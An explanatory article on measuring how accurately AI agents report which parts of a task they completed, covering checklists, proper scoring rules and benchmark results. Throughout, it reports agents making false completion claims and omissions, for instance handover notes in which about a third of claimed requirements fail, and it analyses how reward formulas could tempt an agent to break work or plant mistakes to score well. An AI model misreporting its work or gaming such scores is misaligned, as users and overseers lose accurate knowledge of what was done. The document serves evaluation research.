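# Scoring how accurately AI agents report which parts of a task they completed

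## What a partial-completion estimate is

A partial-completion estimate is an AI agent's statement of how much of a task, or which parts of it, the agent has completed. Many tasks have several separate conditions, and an agent may meet most of them, miss a few, and still report that the task is done. The person reading the report has to decide whether to use the work, return it, or check it, usually without having watched the agent do it. Research on these estimates covers how to get an agent to report on each condition, how to check the report, and how to give credit for an accurate one.

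A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor. Software called a harness or scaffold repeatedly passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results until the model stops. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt, including every output, tool call and intermediate result. The transcript normally ends with a final report to the user. The guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. A flight-booking agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

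Developers train many agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to do more of what received a high reward. If the score is based only on the finished files, the reward doesn't depend directly on whether the final report is true.

### Four reports on the same work

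Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add a password reset to a website and lists ten requirements. A requirement is one condition that a checker can judge met or unmet separately from the others. The checker may be a verifier, which is a program that checks files, tests or system state, or a judge, which is a language model that assesses the evidence. The agent's code meets seven of the ten requirements. The last column of the table shows the probabilities the agent might give if the user asked.

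| Requirement | State of the work | Agent's probability that it is met |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The sign-in page has a "forgot password" link | met | 0.99 |
| 2. The link opens a form that accepts an e-mail address | met | 0.99 |
| 3. The site sends an e-mail with a reset link | met | 0.95 |
| 4. The reset link expires after one hour | met | 0.60 |
| 5. The reset link works only once | unmet | 0.40 |
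| 6. A new password needs at least twelve characters | met | 0.95 |
| 7. The site stores the new password only in scrambled form | met | 0.95 |
| 8. A reset signs the account out on all other devices | unmet | 0.05 |
| 9. The site limits reset requests to five an hour | unmet | 0.02 |
| 10. All of the site's earlier tests still pass | met | 0.99 |

The shortest report the agent could write is "done". This is a completion claim, meaning a statement that the whole task is done, and it is a false completion claim because three requirements are unmet. The user learns that the agent has stopped but nothing about the gaps, which are serious on this site. Anyone who sees the reset e-mail within the hour can use its link a second time, and an intruder who has already signed in stays signed in after the owner changes the password.

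A user who reads "about 70% done" at least knows not to publish the site yet. But the three missing requirements could be any of 120 combinations, so the user still has to test everything to find the gaps. The 70% could also be a share of the requirements or of the hours of labour, and these may differ because the last three requirements may take longer than the first seven. If it is a share of the requirements, it includes requirement 10, which was met before the agent started. An agent that did nothing could therefore truthfully report 10%, and the agent in the example has met six of the nine requirements that called for new work.

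The same problem occurs in measurements on real tasks. *SWE-Residual* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents take over work that another agent left unfinished. The share of passing tests describes the current state, not the fraction of the work the first agent did, because some tests passed before anyone began. Of 165 unfinished states in one part of the benchmark, 88 had only one to three failing tests. Such states may often be close to finished, but a single failing test can also be the whole task. Eight of the states passed no tests, and seven of those eight belonged to tasks with just one test, where the percentage can only be 0 or 100.

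A checklist is the simplest per-requirement report. In the example, it would copy the middle column of the table, with seven items marked met and three marked unmet. The user can see what to fix, or ask the agent to fix, but not how well supported each mark is. The agent may have clicked through the sign-in page to confirm requirement 1 and only glanced at the code for requirement 4, but both get the same tick.

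Giving a probability for each item makes that difference visible. A user with ten minutes to check the work would test requirements 4 and 5 first, since the agent is unsure of both. The coarser reports can also be derived from the probabilities. Marking every item above one half as met reproduces the checklist, and adding up the probabilities gives an expected 6.89 of the ten requirements met, or "about 70%". The checklist can't be recovered from the percentage, nor the probabilities from the checklist. The chance that all ten requirements are met is at most the probability of the least likely one, here 2%.

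One weakness of probabilities is that users can't tell from a single report whether they are reliable. They are useful if, over many reports, about 60% of the items marked 0.60 turn out to be met. Checking this requires a record of past reports and a scoring formula.

### Task score and report score

The four reports describe the same code, so the task score, the credit for requirements actually met, is seven out of ten in every case. The report score is credit for the accuracy of the report, whatever the quality of the work, and here "done" and the checklist come out far apart. The two scores can vary independently:

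| | Accurate report | Inaccurate report |
|---|---|---|
| **Good work** | The code meets all ten requirements and the agent marks all ten as met. Both scores are high. | The code meets all ten, but the agent marks three as unmet. The task score is high and the report score is low. The user spends time repairing code that works. |
| **Poor work** | The code meets three requirements; the agent marks those three as met and seven as unmet. The task score is low and the report score is high. The user knows what remains. | The code meets three requirements and the agent reports "done". Both scores are low. The user finds the gaps later, or never. |

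Averaging the task score and the report score into one grade can hide whether the agent misled the user. Suppose the report score is the share of requirements that the agent described correctly. An agent that meets three of ten requirements and reports on all ten correctly gets 0.3 for the task and 1.0 for the report, an average of 0.65. An agent that meets seven and reports that all ten are done gets 0.7 for each, an average of 0.70. The grades are almost equal, though the first agent's user has a correct list of what is missing and the second's has been misled about three requirements.

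The report score isn't enough on its own either, because an agent that does no work and marks every requirement as not done has made a perfectly accurate report. Any scheme that rewards accuracy must also reward completing the work.

### Nearly finished and finished

According to Anthropic's guide, a task score can be weighted (the combined result has to reach a threshold), binary (every check has to pass), or a mixture of the two. The choice matters a good deal to users. If the site in the example failed only requirement 3 and never sent the e-mail, it would meet nine of the ten requirements, but nobody could reset a password.

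There is also an arithmetical reason why a high share of met requirements can go with a low rate of finished tasks. Suppose a task has N requirements, each of which fails with probability ε, independently of the rest. The probability that none fails is then

(1 − ε)^N, which is never more than e^(−εN).

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the bound for steps in a chain of reasoning, and the same proof works for requirements. If the requirements are independent, their N success probabilities can be multiplied together, and the bound follows because the logarithm of 1 − ε is at most −ε. An agent that meets each requirement with probability 0.95 completes a ten-requirement task about 60% of the time. With twenty requirements, that falls to 36%, and with fifty, to 8%. To complete a ten-requirement task 95% of the time, the agent would have to meet each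 requirement with a probability of about 99.5%.

This assumes that the requirements succeed or fail independently. If all ten succeed or fail together, perhaps because they depend on one database connection, the agent completes the task 95% of the time. If failures never coincide, so that each bad run misses exactly one requirement, the agent completes the task 50% of the time. The average share of requirements met is 95% in all three cases, so someone who knows only that average cannot tell which case applies.

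Real agents seem to fall somewhere between independent failures and failing all at once. *SWE-IF* (2025), a benchmark that attaches several instructions to each coding task, found that most advanced models scored below 50 on satisfying all the instructions once there were three or more, and attributed the decline to this kind of multiplication. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for a rough test of independence. It used a panel of three judges to grade eight models on 217 coding tasks, with an average of about 33 yes-or-no checks per task, most of them on rules about how to work. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, met 85.6% of the checks and met every check in 28.1% of tasks. If the checks had been independent, it would have met all 33 in fewer than 1% of tasks. A rate of 28% is roughly what eight independent checks would give. This calculation ignores differences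 in length between tasks, and the scoring leaves out checks that a run never triggers, but the gap is too wide for either to matter much, so failures are concentrated in some tasks while others have none.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. The same model met 84.4% of checks and completed 28.4% of tasks in the Claude Code harness, but met 89.3% of checks and completed 20.0% of tasks in the Kilo harness.

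### Partial and complete delivery in SWE-CoWork

More recent agents show an even wider gap on long assignments. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested eleven models on 101 development assignments, each in a different real code repository. The agent joins a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, receives a brief handoff, and has to work out the requirements from its colleagues and the company's records. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade-press account of the benchmark, the agent has eight hours, an average of six colleagues hold the requirements, and the reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files.

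The main measure of partial success is the share of fail-to-pass tests that the agent's code passes. These tests fail before the work starts and should pass once it is complete, so the agent gets no credit for what already worked. An assignment counts as complete only when all its tests pass. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the fail-to-pass tests and completed 8 of 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. No other model completed more than one.

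Xuan gave two models the complete requirements at the start to test whether agents were failing because they hadn't found out what their colleagues wanted. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points, to almost 79% for GPT-6 Astra, but the number of completed assignments did not change. This is hard to explain if the pieces of an assignment fail independently. If each piece succeeds 63% of the time, a completion rate of 8% corresponds to five or six independent pieces, and raising each piece's success rate to 79% should have more than tripled the completion rate. The extra passes were apparently in assignments that were still incomplete in other ways.

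Under all-or-nothing scoring, one faulty test can fail finished work. Anthropic's guide mentions tasks whose tests may assume a file path that the instructions never gave, and advises evaluators to suspect the task when capable models never pass it. Agents can still score well above single figures under strict scoring. In *ORGWorld*, Wong (2026) used a similar rule for 56 simulated office workdays, counting a day as solved only if the agent completed every required responsibility and took no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models solved less than 20%. The tasks differ too much from SWE-CoWork's to compare the models directly, but the results show that some agents now finish long, many-part tasks more than half the time, at least in that setting.

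A checklist that an agent writes for itself leaves out any requirement the agent never learned about. In SWE-CoWork, Claude Opus 5.5 obtained only 64% of the requirements that its colleagues held. According to Cornelißen, it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. Every line of such an agent's checklist could be correct, and the report would still be an omission, meaning that it leaves a gap in the work unmentioned without explicitly denying it. The password reset example avoids this problem because the user supplied all ten requirements.

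The lines that the agent did write were often wrong. In SWE-CoWork, Claude Opus 5.5's handover notes reported 826 requirements as completed, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. This count covers one model and does not separate honest mistakes from claims that the agent's own transcript contradicts. About 69% of the requirements reported as completed passed, compared with 64% of fail-to-pass tests overall, so reading "completed" may have told a user little about whether that requirement worked. The comparison is loose because requirements and tests are different units. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian et al., 2026) also lists unsupported claims of completion among the recurring failures of agents that build other agents.

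## Turning a per-requirement report into a score

A report score compares what the agent stated about each requirement with what a verifier or judge found. All the formulas assume that finding is correct, so a faulty verifier or judge distorts the score.

### Counting correct marks

The simplest score for a checklist is per-item accuracy, the share of requirements that the agent marked correctly. In the password reset example, requirements 5, 8 and 9 are unmet, so a report of "all met" is right about the other seven and scores 70%. Now suppose an agent correctly reports that seven of the ten are met, but names requirements 1, 2 and 3 as the unmet ones. Its accuracy is 40%, because it marked three working features as missing and three missing features as working. An evaluator who compared only the counts would find no error.

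Accuracy treats a false alarm and an unreported gap as equally bad. Precision and recall separate them. For the unmet requirements, the formulas are

precision = (unmet requirements marked unmet) / (all requirements marked unmet)

recall = (unmet requirements marked unmet) / (all unmet requirements).

Recall is the share of unmet requirements that the report marks as unmet, and precision is the share of requirements marked as unmet that really are. The "All met" report has a recall of 0, and its precision is undefined because it marks nothing as unmet. The report that names the wrong three scores 0 on both. A cautious agent that marks requirements 4, 5, 8 and 9 as unmet has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.75, so its user learns of every unmet requirement but checks one that was met. Either measure is easy to inflate if the evaluator ignores the other. For example, marking all ten requirements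 as unmet gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.30.

Evaluators often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The score depends on whether the class to be detected is unmet requirements or met ones. "All met" has an F1 of 0 by convention when the class is unmet requirements, but a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82 when it is met requirements. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) criticise F1 and precision for depending on this arbitrary choice. Anyone who publishes such a figure for completion reports should say which class it refers to, and users usually care about the unmet class.

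### The Brier score

Ticks and crosses throw away the agent's degree of certainty. To score probabilities, let yᵢ be 1 if requirement i is met and 0 if it is unmet, and let qᵢ be the probability of "met" that the agent stated. The mean Brier score over N requirements is

(1/N) × Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)².

A perfect score is 0. An agent that reports with certainty that all ten requirements are met has a squared error of 1 on each of the three unmet requirements and 0 on the rest, so it scores 3/10 = 0.30. An agent that states a probability of 0.7 for every requirement scores (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. An agent that states 0.9 for the seven met requirements and 0.2 for the three unmet ones scores (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.04)/10 = 0.019.

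A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never improve its expected score by stating something other than its true belief, and strictly proper if any other statement makes the expected score worse. The standard treatment is *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007). According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

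The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. Suppose the agent believes that a requirement is met with probability p and states q. Its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when q = p. So the agent does best by stating p, and any other number worsens its expected score by the square of the difference.

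The same holds for a weighted sum. If requirement i has the weight wᵢ, the expected total is

Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ)² + Σ wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

and with positive weights each term of the first sum is smallest at qᵢ = pᵢ. The requirements don't have to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. An evaluator can therefore give the reusable reset link, requirement 5, three times the weight of the others without tempting the agent to misstate anything. "All met" would then score 5/12, or 0.42, instead of 0.30. The evaluator does have to fix the weights before the agent reports. If the agent may leave requirements out, it is in effect choosing its own weights, and it will drop the ones it is unsure about.

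Some scores that look just as reasonable are not proper, such as the plain distance |q − y|. An agent that believes requirement 4 is met with probability 0.60 expects an error of 0.48 if it states 0.60, but only 0.40 if it states 1. Under this score, an agent does best to state 1 whenever its probability is above one half. Per-item accuracy is proper, as Gneiting and Raftery point out for the general zero-one score, but it is not strictly proper, because an agent that is 51% sure and an agent that is 99% sure both tick the box and get the same score.

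Calibration on its own isn't enough either. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the stated probabilities into bins and averages the gap between the mean probability and the share of items that came true in each bin. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses it with ten bins, alongside the Brier score, to evaluate language models. Stating 0.7 for every requirement gives a calibration error of zero, since seven of the ten are met, but the user can't learn from it which three are unmet. The report with 0.9 and 0.2 is more useful, yet its calibration error is 0.13. The Brier score rates that report as better because it also penalises forecasts that fail to separate met from unmet requirements.

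### The logarithmic score

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is −ln q if the requirement is met and −ln(1 − q) if it is not. Lower scores are again better. The expected score is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope in q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The slope is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum is at q = p and the rule is strictly proper.

Here is how the two rules score six reports on the same work. The last row uses the probabilities, ranging from 0.02 to 0.99, in the original table of requirements.

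| Report | Accuracy | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct checklist, stated with certainty | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| "All met", stated with certainty | 70% | 0.30 | infinite |
| Seven met, wrong three named, stated with certainty | 40% | 0.60 | infinite |
| 0.7 for every requirement | 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 for the met, 0.2 for the unmet | 100% | 0.019 | 0.141 |
| The agent's original probabilities | 100% | 0.033 | 0.128 |

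The order of the last two rows depends on the scoring rule. Nearly all of the original report's Brier score comes from requirements 4 and 5, where the agent stated 0.60 and 0.40. The logarithmic score gives more credit for stating 0.99 instead of 0.9 on the easy requirements, and here that outweighs the loss on requirements 4 and 5. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can disagree about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data. Properness guarantees only that an agent can't expect a better score by misreporting its beliefs, so the choice between two flawed reporters still depends on which errors matter to the user.

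Gneiting and Raftery describe one way to choose a scoring rule. A user will rely on a requirement without testing it if confidence that it was met is above some threshold, which depends on how much worse a missed fault would be than a needless test. Every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events weights these thresholds in some way. The Brier score weights them all equally, while the logarithmic score gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. For the requirement that passwords be stored in scrambled form, where a user might want 99.9% confidence, the logarithmic score better measures differences in confidence near the user's threshold.

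The drawback of the logarithmic score is that one item can outweigh all the others. If an agent reports a 0.99 probability that it met a requirement it didn't meet, the penalty is 4.6 under the logarithmic score and 0.98 under the Brier score. At 0.9999, the penalties are 9.2 and 1.00. An agent that was rightly confident receives the same penalty if a judge wrongly marks a met requirement as unmet. The Brier score therefore seems the safer default for checklists graded by fallible judges.

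### An agent can make its own forecasts come true

Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't control the rain, an agent controls whether a requirement is met. This gives it an incentive to do nothing and report that accurately. The amount of task credit needed to outweigh that incentive can be calculated.

Suppose the agent earns y − k(q − y)² for each requirement, where y is 1 if the requirement is met and 0 if not, q is the agent's reported probability that it is met, and (q − y)² is the Brier score. An honest agent with a probability p of success expects to earn p − kp(1 − p). With k = 1 this is p², so better work always raises the expected score. Damani and colleagues prove this result for single answers to questions. With k above 1, the expected score falls as p rises from zero, because the slope there is 1 − k. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence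 calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classifies the combination as safe only for k up to 1.

No weight is small enough to make the logarithmic score safe in this way. Requirement 4 has a 60% chance of success, so one point of task credit minus the logarithmic score gives an honest agent 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. An agent that deliberately breaks the feature and states 0 gets exactly 0. The Brier score can be made safe because it is bounded. For any proper rule in "higher is better" form, the honest expected score changes with p at the rate S(met) − S(unmet), where both scores are for the honest report. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, that rate is never below −1, so task credit of more than one point per met requirement always rewards better work. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so the reward for making failure certain can outweigh any fixed credit.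 This problem matters most when developers add the report score to a training reward.

### Counts and percentages

Some agents report only a number, such as "seven of ten" or "70%". Let X be the number of requirements actually met and a the number the agent states. The two common penalties are the squared error (a − X)² and the absolute error |a − X|. The expected squared error is (a − μ)² plus the variance of X, where μ is the mean of X, so the agent minimizes it by stating the mean. The agent minimizes the expected absolute error by stating the median, because raising a slightly increases the error when X is at or below a and reduces it when X is above a, and the median is the point where these two cases are equally likely.

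The mean and the median can be far apart. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 55% chance that all ten requirements work and a 45% chance that a broken database connection has left only two working. The mean is 6.4 and the median is 10. The agent minimises its expected squared error by reporting 6.4, but minimises its expected absolute error by reporting 10. Its expected absolute error is 3.6 if it reports 10 and 3.96 if it reports 6.4. In general, an agent that is more than 50% sure of complete success minimises its expected absolute error by claiming complete success.

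Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, warned against asking for a number without saying which kind. In a simulation of 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price, Gneiting compared a statistician who forecast the true mean for each day, an optimist who always said 5 and a pessimist who always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error (5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist), but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist had the lowest relative error. Gneiting advises either telling the forecaster the scoring formula in advance or asking for a named quantity, such as the mean, and scoring it with a formula that rewards reporting that quantity.

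For partial completion, the mean has a practical advantage over the median because it equals the sum of the item probabilities, whether or not the requirements are independent. A count of 6.89 therefore fits the agent's original probabilities exactly. The median depends on how failures cluster as well as on the item probabilities.

To compare tasks of different sizes, evaluators divide by the number of requirements. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, use this formula in PushBench, a benchmark where agents must complete a target number N of items:

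normalised count error = |reported − verified| / max(1, N).

The max(1, N) only prevents a division by zero. When seven requirements are met, "all ten" and "four of ten" both have an error of 0.3. The formula doesn't show whether a report is too high or too low, so Cai and colleagues call reports that exceed the verified count "progress inflation". Because the measure is an absolute error, an agent scores best by reporting the median of its estimates, which can encourage rounding up. The measure also gives a perfect score to the agent that named the wrong three requirements, because its count is correct. It therefore suits tasks with interchangeable items, such as collecting 100 files, better than lists of distinct requirements.

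### When most requirements are met

As agents meet more requirements, a report that always says "all met" scores higher on accuracy. In OctoBench, the best model met 85.6% of the checks, so a program that printed "all met" after each of its tasks would have been right about roughly 86% of the checks. If a task has twenty requirements and one is unmet, "all met" scores 95%. An agent that identifies the unmet requirement but also raises two false alarms scores 90%, even though only its report would help the user fix anything.

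Balanced accuracy corrects this by averaging the share of met requirements marked met and the share of unmet requirements marked unmet. "All met" gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50, and so does "all unmet". The agent that found the gap gets (17/19 + 1)/2 = 0.95. In the password reset example, marking the wrong three requirements unmet gives (4/7 + 0)/2 = 0.29, which is lower than the 0.50 for marking them all the same way. The formula is undefined for a task where every requirement is met, because there are no unmet requirements to take a share of, so evaluators have to pool the requirements from many tasks before applying it.

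Collot and colleagues recommend using balanced accuracy to choose among judges. Their argument uses an equivalent measure, Youden's J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The same reasoning applies to agents that judge their own work. If a share π of requirements is unmet, an agent will mark as unmet a share equal to its false alarm rate plus J × π. This share stays the same however much work is missing if J = 0, and equals π if J = 1.

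Balanced accuracy rewards an agent for marking a requirement "unmet" when it is only more doubtful than usual. If 5% of requirements are usually unmet, a correct "unmet" counts for nineteen times as much as a correct "met", so the agent does best by marking a requirement unmet whenever its chance of being unmet is above 5%. An "unmet" mark is then a sensible warning for a user who plans to test the flagged items, but it misleads one who takes it literally.

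For probabilities, the usual remedy is a skill score, which measures improvement over a simple reference forecast:

Brier skill score = 1 − (agent's Brier score) / (reference Brier score).

The natural reference is a report that gives every item the base rate, the share of requirements usually met, as its probability. If the base rate is 0.7, the reference scores 0.21 in the example. Reporting "all met" with certainty then has a skill of 1 − 0.30/0.21 = −0.43, and the report with 0.9 and 0.2 has a skill of 0.91. A negative skill means the user would have been better off with the base rate than with the report.

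Skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. Gneiting and Raftery explain this, citing Murphy (1973), who also found that the advantage of misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. On a single requirement, the distortion is large. With a reference of 0.7, the formula divides the agent's error by 0.09 if the requirement is met and by 0.49 if it is not, so errors on met requirements count more than five times as much. An agent that believes the probability is 0.70 would get its best expected score by stating 0.93. Subtracting the reference score instead of dividing by it avoids the problem, because the agent's statement doesn't affect the reference score. Evaluators can publish the ratio over thousands of requirements and use the difference wherever the score affects the agent.

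Base rates also matter when comparing two agents. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only on the same set of events, and two coding agents never have quite the same set, since each produces its own successes and failures. An agent that always states its own base rate gets a Brier score of about 0.05 if it meets 95% of requirements, and 0.25 if it meets half. A fair comparison measures each agent's score against the score it would get this way, and reports the task scores separately.

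### The chance that everything is met

Suppose an agent knows from experience that exactly one of its ten requirements has failed, but not which one. It honestly reports a 0.9 probability that each requirement is complete. These probabilities are calibrated, but the chance that the whole task is complete is zero. The same probabilities would also be calibrated if the requirements failed independently or all together. The expected Brier score is 0.09 in all three cases, and they can't be distinguished by any score computed item by item.

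The chance that all requirements are met still can't be higher than the lowest probability for any single requirement. It also can't be lower than one minus the sum of the individual chances of failure, because the chance that at least one requirement fails is at most that sum. With ten requirements at 0.9 each, the chance that all are met could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, which is of little help to someone deciding whether to publish the site.

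Research on multilabel classification, where a program assigns several yes-or-no labels to one object, contains the same result. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) contrasts two penalties. The Hamming loss is the share of labels that are wrong, and a program can minimise it using each label's own probability, even when the labels depend on each other. The subset zero-one loss counts a prediction as wrong unless every label is right, and minimising it generally requires information about those dependencies. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) reaches the same conclusion and finds that maximising the F-measure, the family of scores that includes F1, also requires such information.

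Per-item accuracy can reward an agent for a completion claim that it knows to be false. In the case with exactly one failure, the agent gets the best expected accuracy by marking all ten requirements as met, which makes nine of its answers right every time. If it instead picks one requirement at random to mark as unmet, it gets only 8.2 right on average, although its checklist is entirely correct one time in ten.

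To fix this, the evaluator also asks for the probability that every requirement is met. It scores the answer against the overall result with the Brier formula and adds this score to the item scores with a fixed weight. The weighted sum remains proper, so the agent still does best by answering all eleven questions honestly. In the example, the agent would answer 0 and receive no penalty on the added question. An agent that multiplied its ten probabilities would answer 0.35 and receive a penalty of 0.12.

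The base rate also matters when few assignments are completed, because an agent can get a good Brier score on the overall question by always predicting failure. GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of the 101 assignments in SWE-CoWork, so stating a probability of 0 every time would have scored 0.08. The evaluator should compare the agent's answers with a constant forecast of 8%, which scores 0.07, before concluding that they distinguish finished assignments from unfinished ones.

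### Credit for "not checked"

An agent that never tested requirement 4 can honestly mark it "not checked" instead of "met" or "unmet". This mark is useful to the user, and an evaluator can compare it with the transcript. But the agent scores better by guessing unless the formula gives some credit for "not checked".

Tan and colleagues describe a quiz rule from earlier work by Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold that the examiner chooses. An agent with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong mark loses 3 points, and an agent with the original probabilities would mark eight requirements correctly and leave requirements 4 and 5 as "not checked", scoring 8. Reporting "all met" would score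 7 − 9 = −2, and marking everything "not checked" would score 0. *Reliable Multilabel Classification* (2019) studies this kind of selective answering, which it calls "partial abstention", and traces the idea of a reject option to 1970.

The Brier score can be derived from the quiz rule by applying the rule only to claims that a requirement is met and varying the threshold t. An agent that states the probability q in effect claims the requirement is met at every threshold below q and abstains at every threshold above it. Adding up its scores over all thresholds, with the weight 2(1 − t), gives 1 − (1 − q)² if the requirement is met and −q² if it is not. This equals the earlier score, which gives one point of task credit for a met requirement and subtracts the Brier score. Stating a probability is therefore like answering for users who need less certainty than q and abstaining for those who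 need more.

*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to set the credit for "not checked" when no score may fall below zero. It models students who can study a topic, with effort equivalent to c points, and then learn the answer with probability r. Before studying, they consider the two possible answers equally likely. The rule that awards the fewest points while still making studying worthwhile gives 2c/r for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong one and c/r, half the maximum, for "don't know". Guessing also earns c/r on average, so it has no advantage over "don't know". A student who studies gains a further c/r with probability r, which averages c and exactly offsets the effort. If testing a requirement takes the agent effort equivalent to 0.1 points and settles the matter half the time, the rule gives 0.4 for a correct mark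 and 0.2 for "not checked".

Giving half credit for "not checked" works only when a requirement is as likely to be met as not. When 95% of requirements are met, an agent that marks every one "met" without checking gets 95% of the maximum score, so it would never report that it hadn't checked. The credit for "not checked" has to depend on the base rate.

### Rewarding the work of checking

A proper rule gives the agent an incentive to report what it believes, but the agent may still not check its work, because checking takes time and computing. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, look for the proper rule that gives the largest expected gain from checking when every score must lie between 0 and 1. Without those limits, the evaluator could strengthen any incentive by scaling up the scores.

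For a single yes-or-no question, the best rule depends only on the base rate. The authors call it V-shaped, because the honest expected score, apart from a term that the report can't affect, is lowest for an agent that believes the base rate and rises in a straight line on either side. With a base rate of 0.7, one version pays

- 1 point for correctly marking a requirement unmet,
- 3/7 of a point for correctly marking it met,
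- 0.3 points for "not checked", and
- nothing for a wrong mark.

An agent that hasn't checked a requirement expects 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 from marking it "met" and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 from marking it "unmet", the same as it gets for "not checked". An agent that checks and finds the correct answer expects 0.6. In the password reset example, marking every requirement "met" earns 3.0 of a possible 6.0, as does marking every requirement "not checked". An agent that marks eight requirements correctly and marks 4 and 5 "not checked" earns 5.2.

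The points for marks are in the same proportion as in balanced accuracy with the base rate fixed in advance, so one formula handles both the base-rate problem and the incentive to check. Li and colleagues apply their rule to students who grade each other's proofs against a list of common mistakes, and interpret it as rewarding them for spotting the rarer mistakes. Unlike these students, a coding agent reports on its own work, so it could introduce a rare mistake and then earn points for reporting it. To remove that incentive, the evaluator still has to give more than one point of task credit for each met requirement.

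The Brier score, reversed so that higher is better, gives a weaker incentive to check. At a base rate of 0.7, a check that reveals the truth raises the expected score by 0.21, against 0.30 under the V-shaped rule. The difference is proportionally greater for partial checks. If a quick look at the code moves the agent from 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6, the expected score rises by 0.01 under the Brier score and 0.10 under the V-shaped rule. But the V-shaped rule depends only on which side of the base rate the agent's probability falls, so it gives the agent no incentive to report exact probabilities. Mixing in a small amount of the Brier score makes the rule strictly proper and weakens the incentive to check only slightly. The Brier score also needs no estimate of the base rate, and Li and colleagues prove that its worst case is within a constant factor of the best among rules that don't need one.

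Adding up item scores can weaken the incentive further. Suppose one long test run has an independent one-in-ten chance of settling whether each of ten requirements is met, and leaves the agent at even odds on any it doesn't settle. If each requirement carries a tenth of the total score, the run settles one requirement on average and raises the expected total by only 0.05. Li and colleagues propose scoring the agent only on the requirement where it expects to do best. Under that rule, the run raises the expected score from 0.50 to 0.83, because there is a 65% chance that it settles at least one requirement. The advantage over adding up grows in proportion to the number of items. The rule has a serious drawback for completion reports, because the marks on the other nine requirements no longer affect the score and the user needs all ten.

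Agents usually check requirements one at a time, which is closer to the setting that Hartline and colleagues study. They propose two rules for the total. The first adds up the item scores, subtracts a fixed amount and limits the result to between zero and the maximum. With many items, extreme totals are rare, so each item can count for more than it would in a plain average. The limits can make the rule improper unless the evaluator chooses the amounts carefully. The second rule sets a threshold number of correct marks. An agent that reaches it with no wrong marks gets the full score, each mark short of the threshold halves the score, and a single wrong mark reduces it to zero. This rule suits checks that are rarely conclusive, but one error by the judge would give an honest agent a score of zero.

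Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of these two rules always achieves at least 1/1,091 of the best possible value. The guarantee matters in theory because it doesn't worsen as items are added, but it is far too loose to show how well either rule would work on real agents. They also assume that every item has even odds and that the effort needed for checking is known. Until someone tests these rules on agents, a weighted sum of item scores with a base-rate correction is easier to justify, and its incentives are easier to inspect.

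Evaluators who can't verify every requirement can score a random sample. The agent doesn't know which requirements they will pick, so honest reporting remains its best choice. But the agent's incentive to check its own work falls in proportion to the chance of verification, as Li and colleagues note. If evaluators verify two of the ten requirements, a check that would raise the agent's expected score by 0.30 under full verification raises it by 0.06.

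## How often agents claim completion when parts are missing

Published rates of false completion claims range from well under 1% to about 80%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers count as a false claim and which runs they include in the denominator, so a rate means little without both.

### Unread files in OverclaimBench

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents' claims to have read the files they had to review, which are easy to check against a transcript. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios. Three concern code: auditing the security of a billing service (100 files), reviewing an infrastructure configuration (100 files) and deciding whether to release a new version of a payments service (221 files). In the fourth, the agent vets 240 files of mathematical proofs. In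 the fifth, it turns 519 documents from a software team's backlog into a plan for the team's next round of work.

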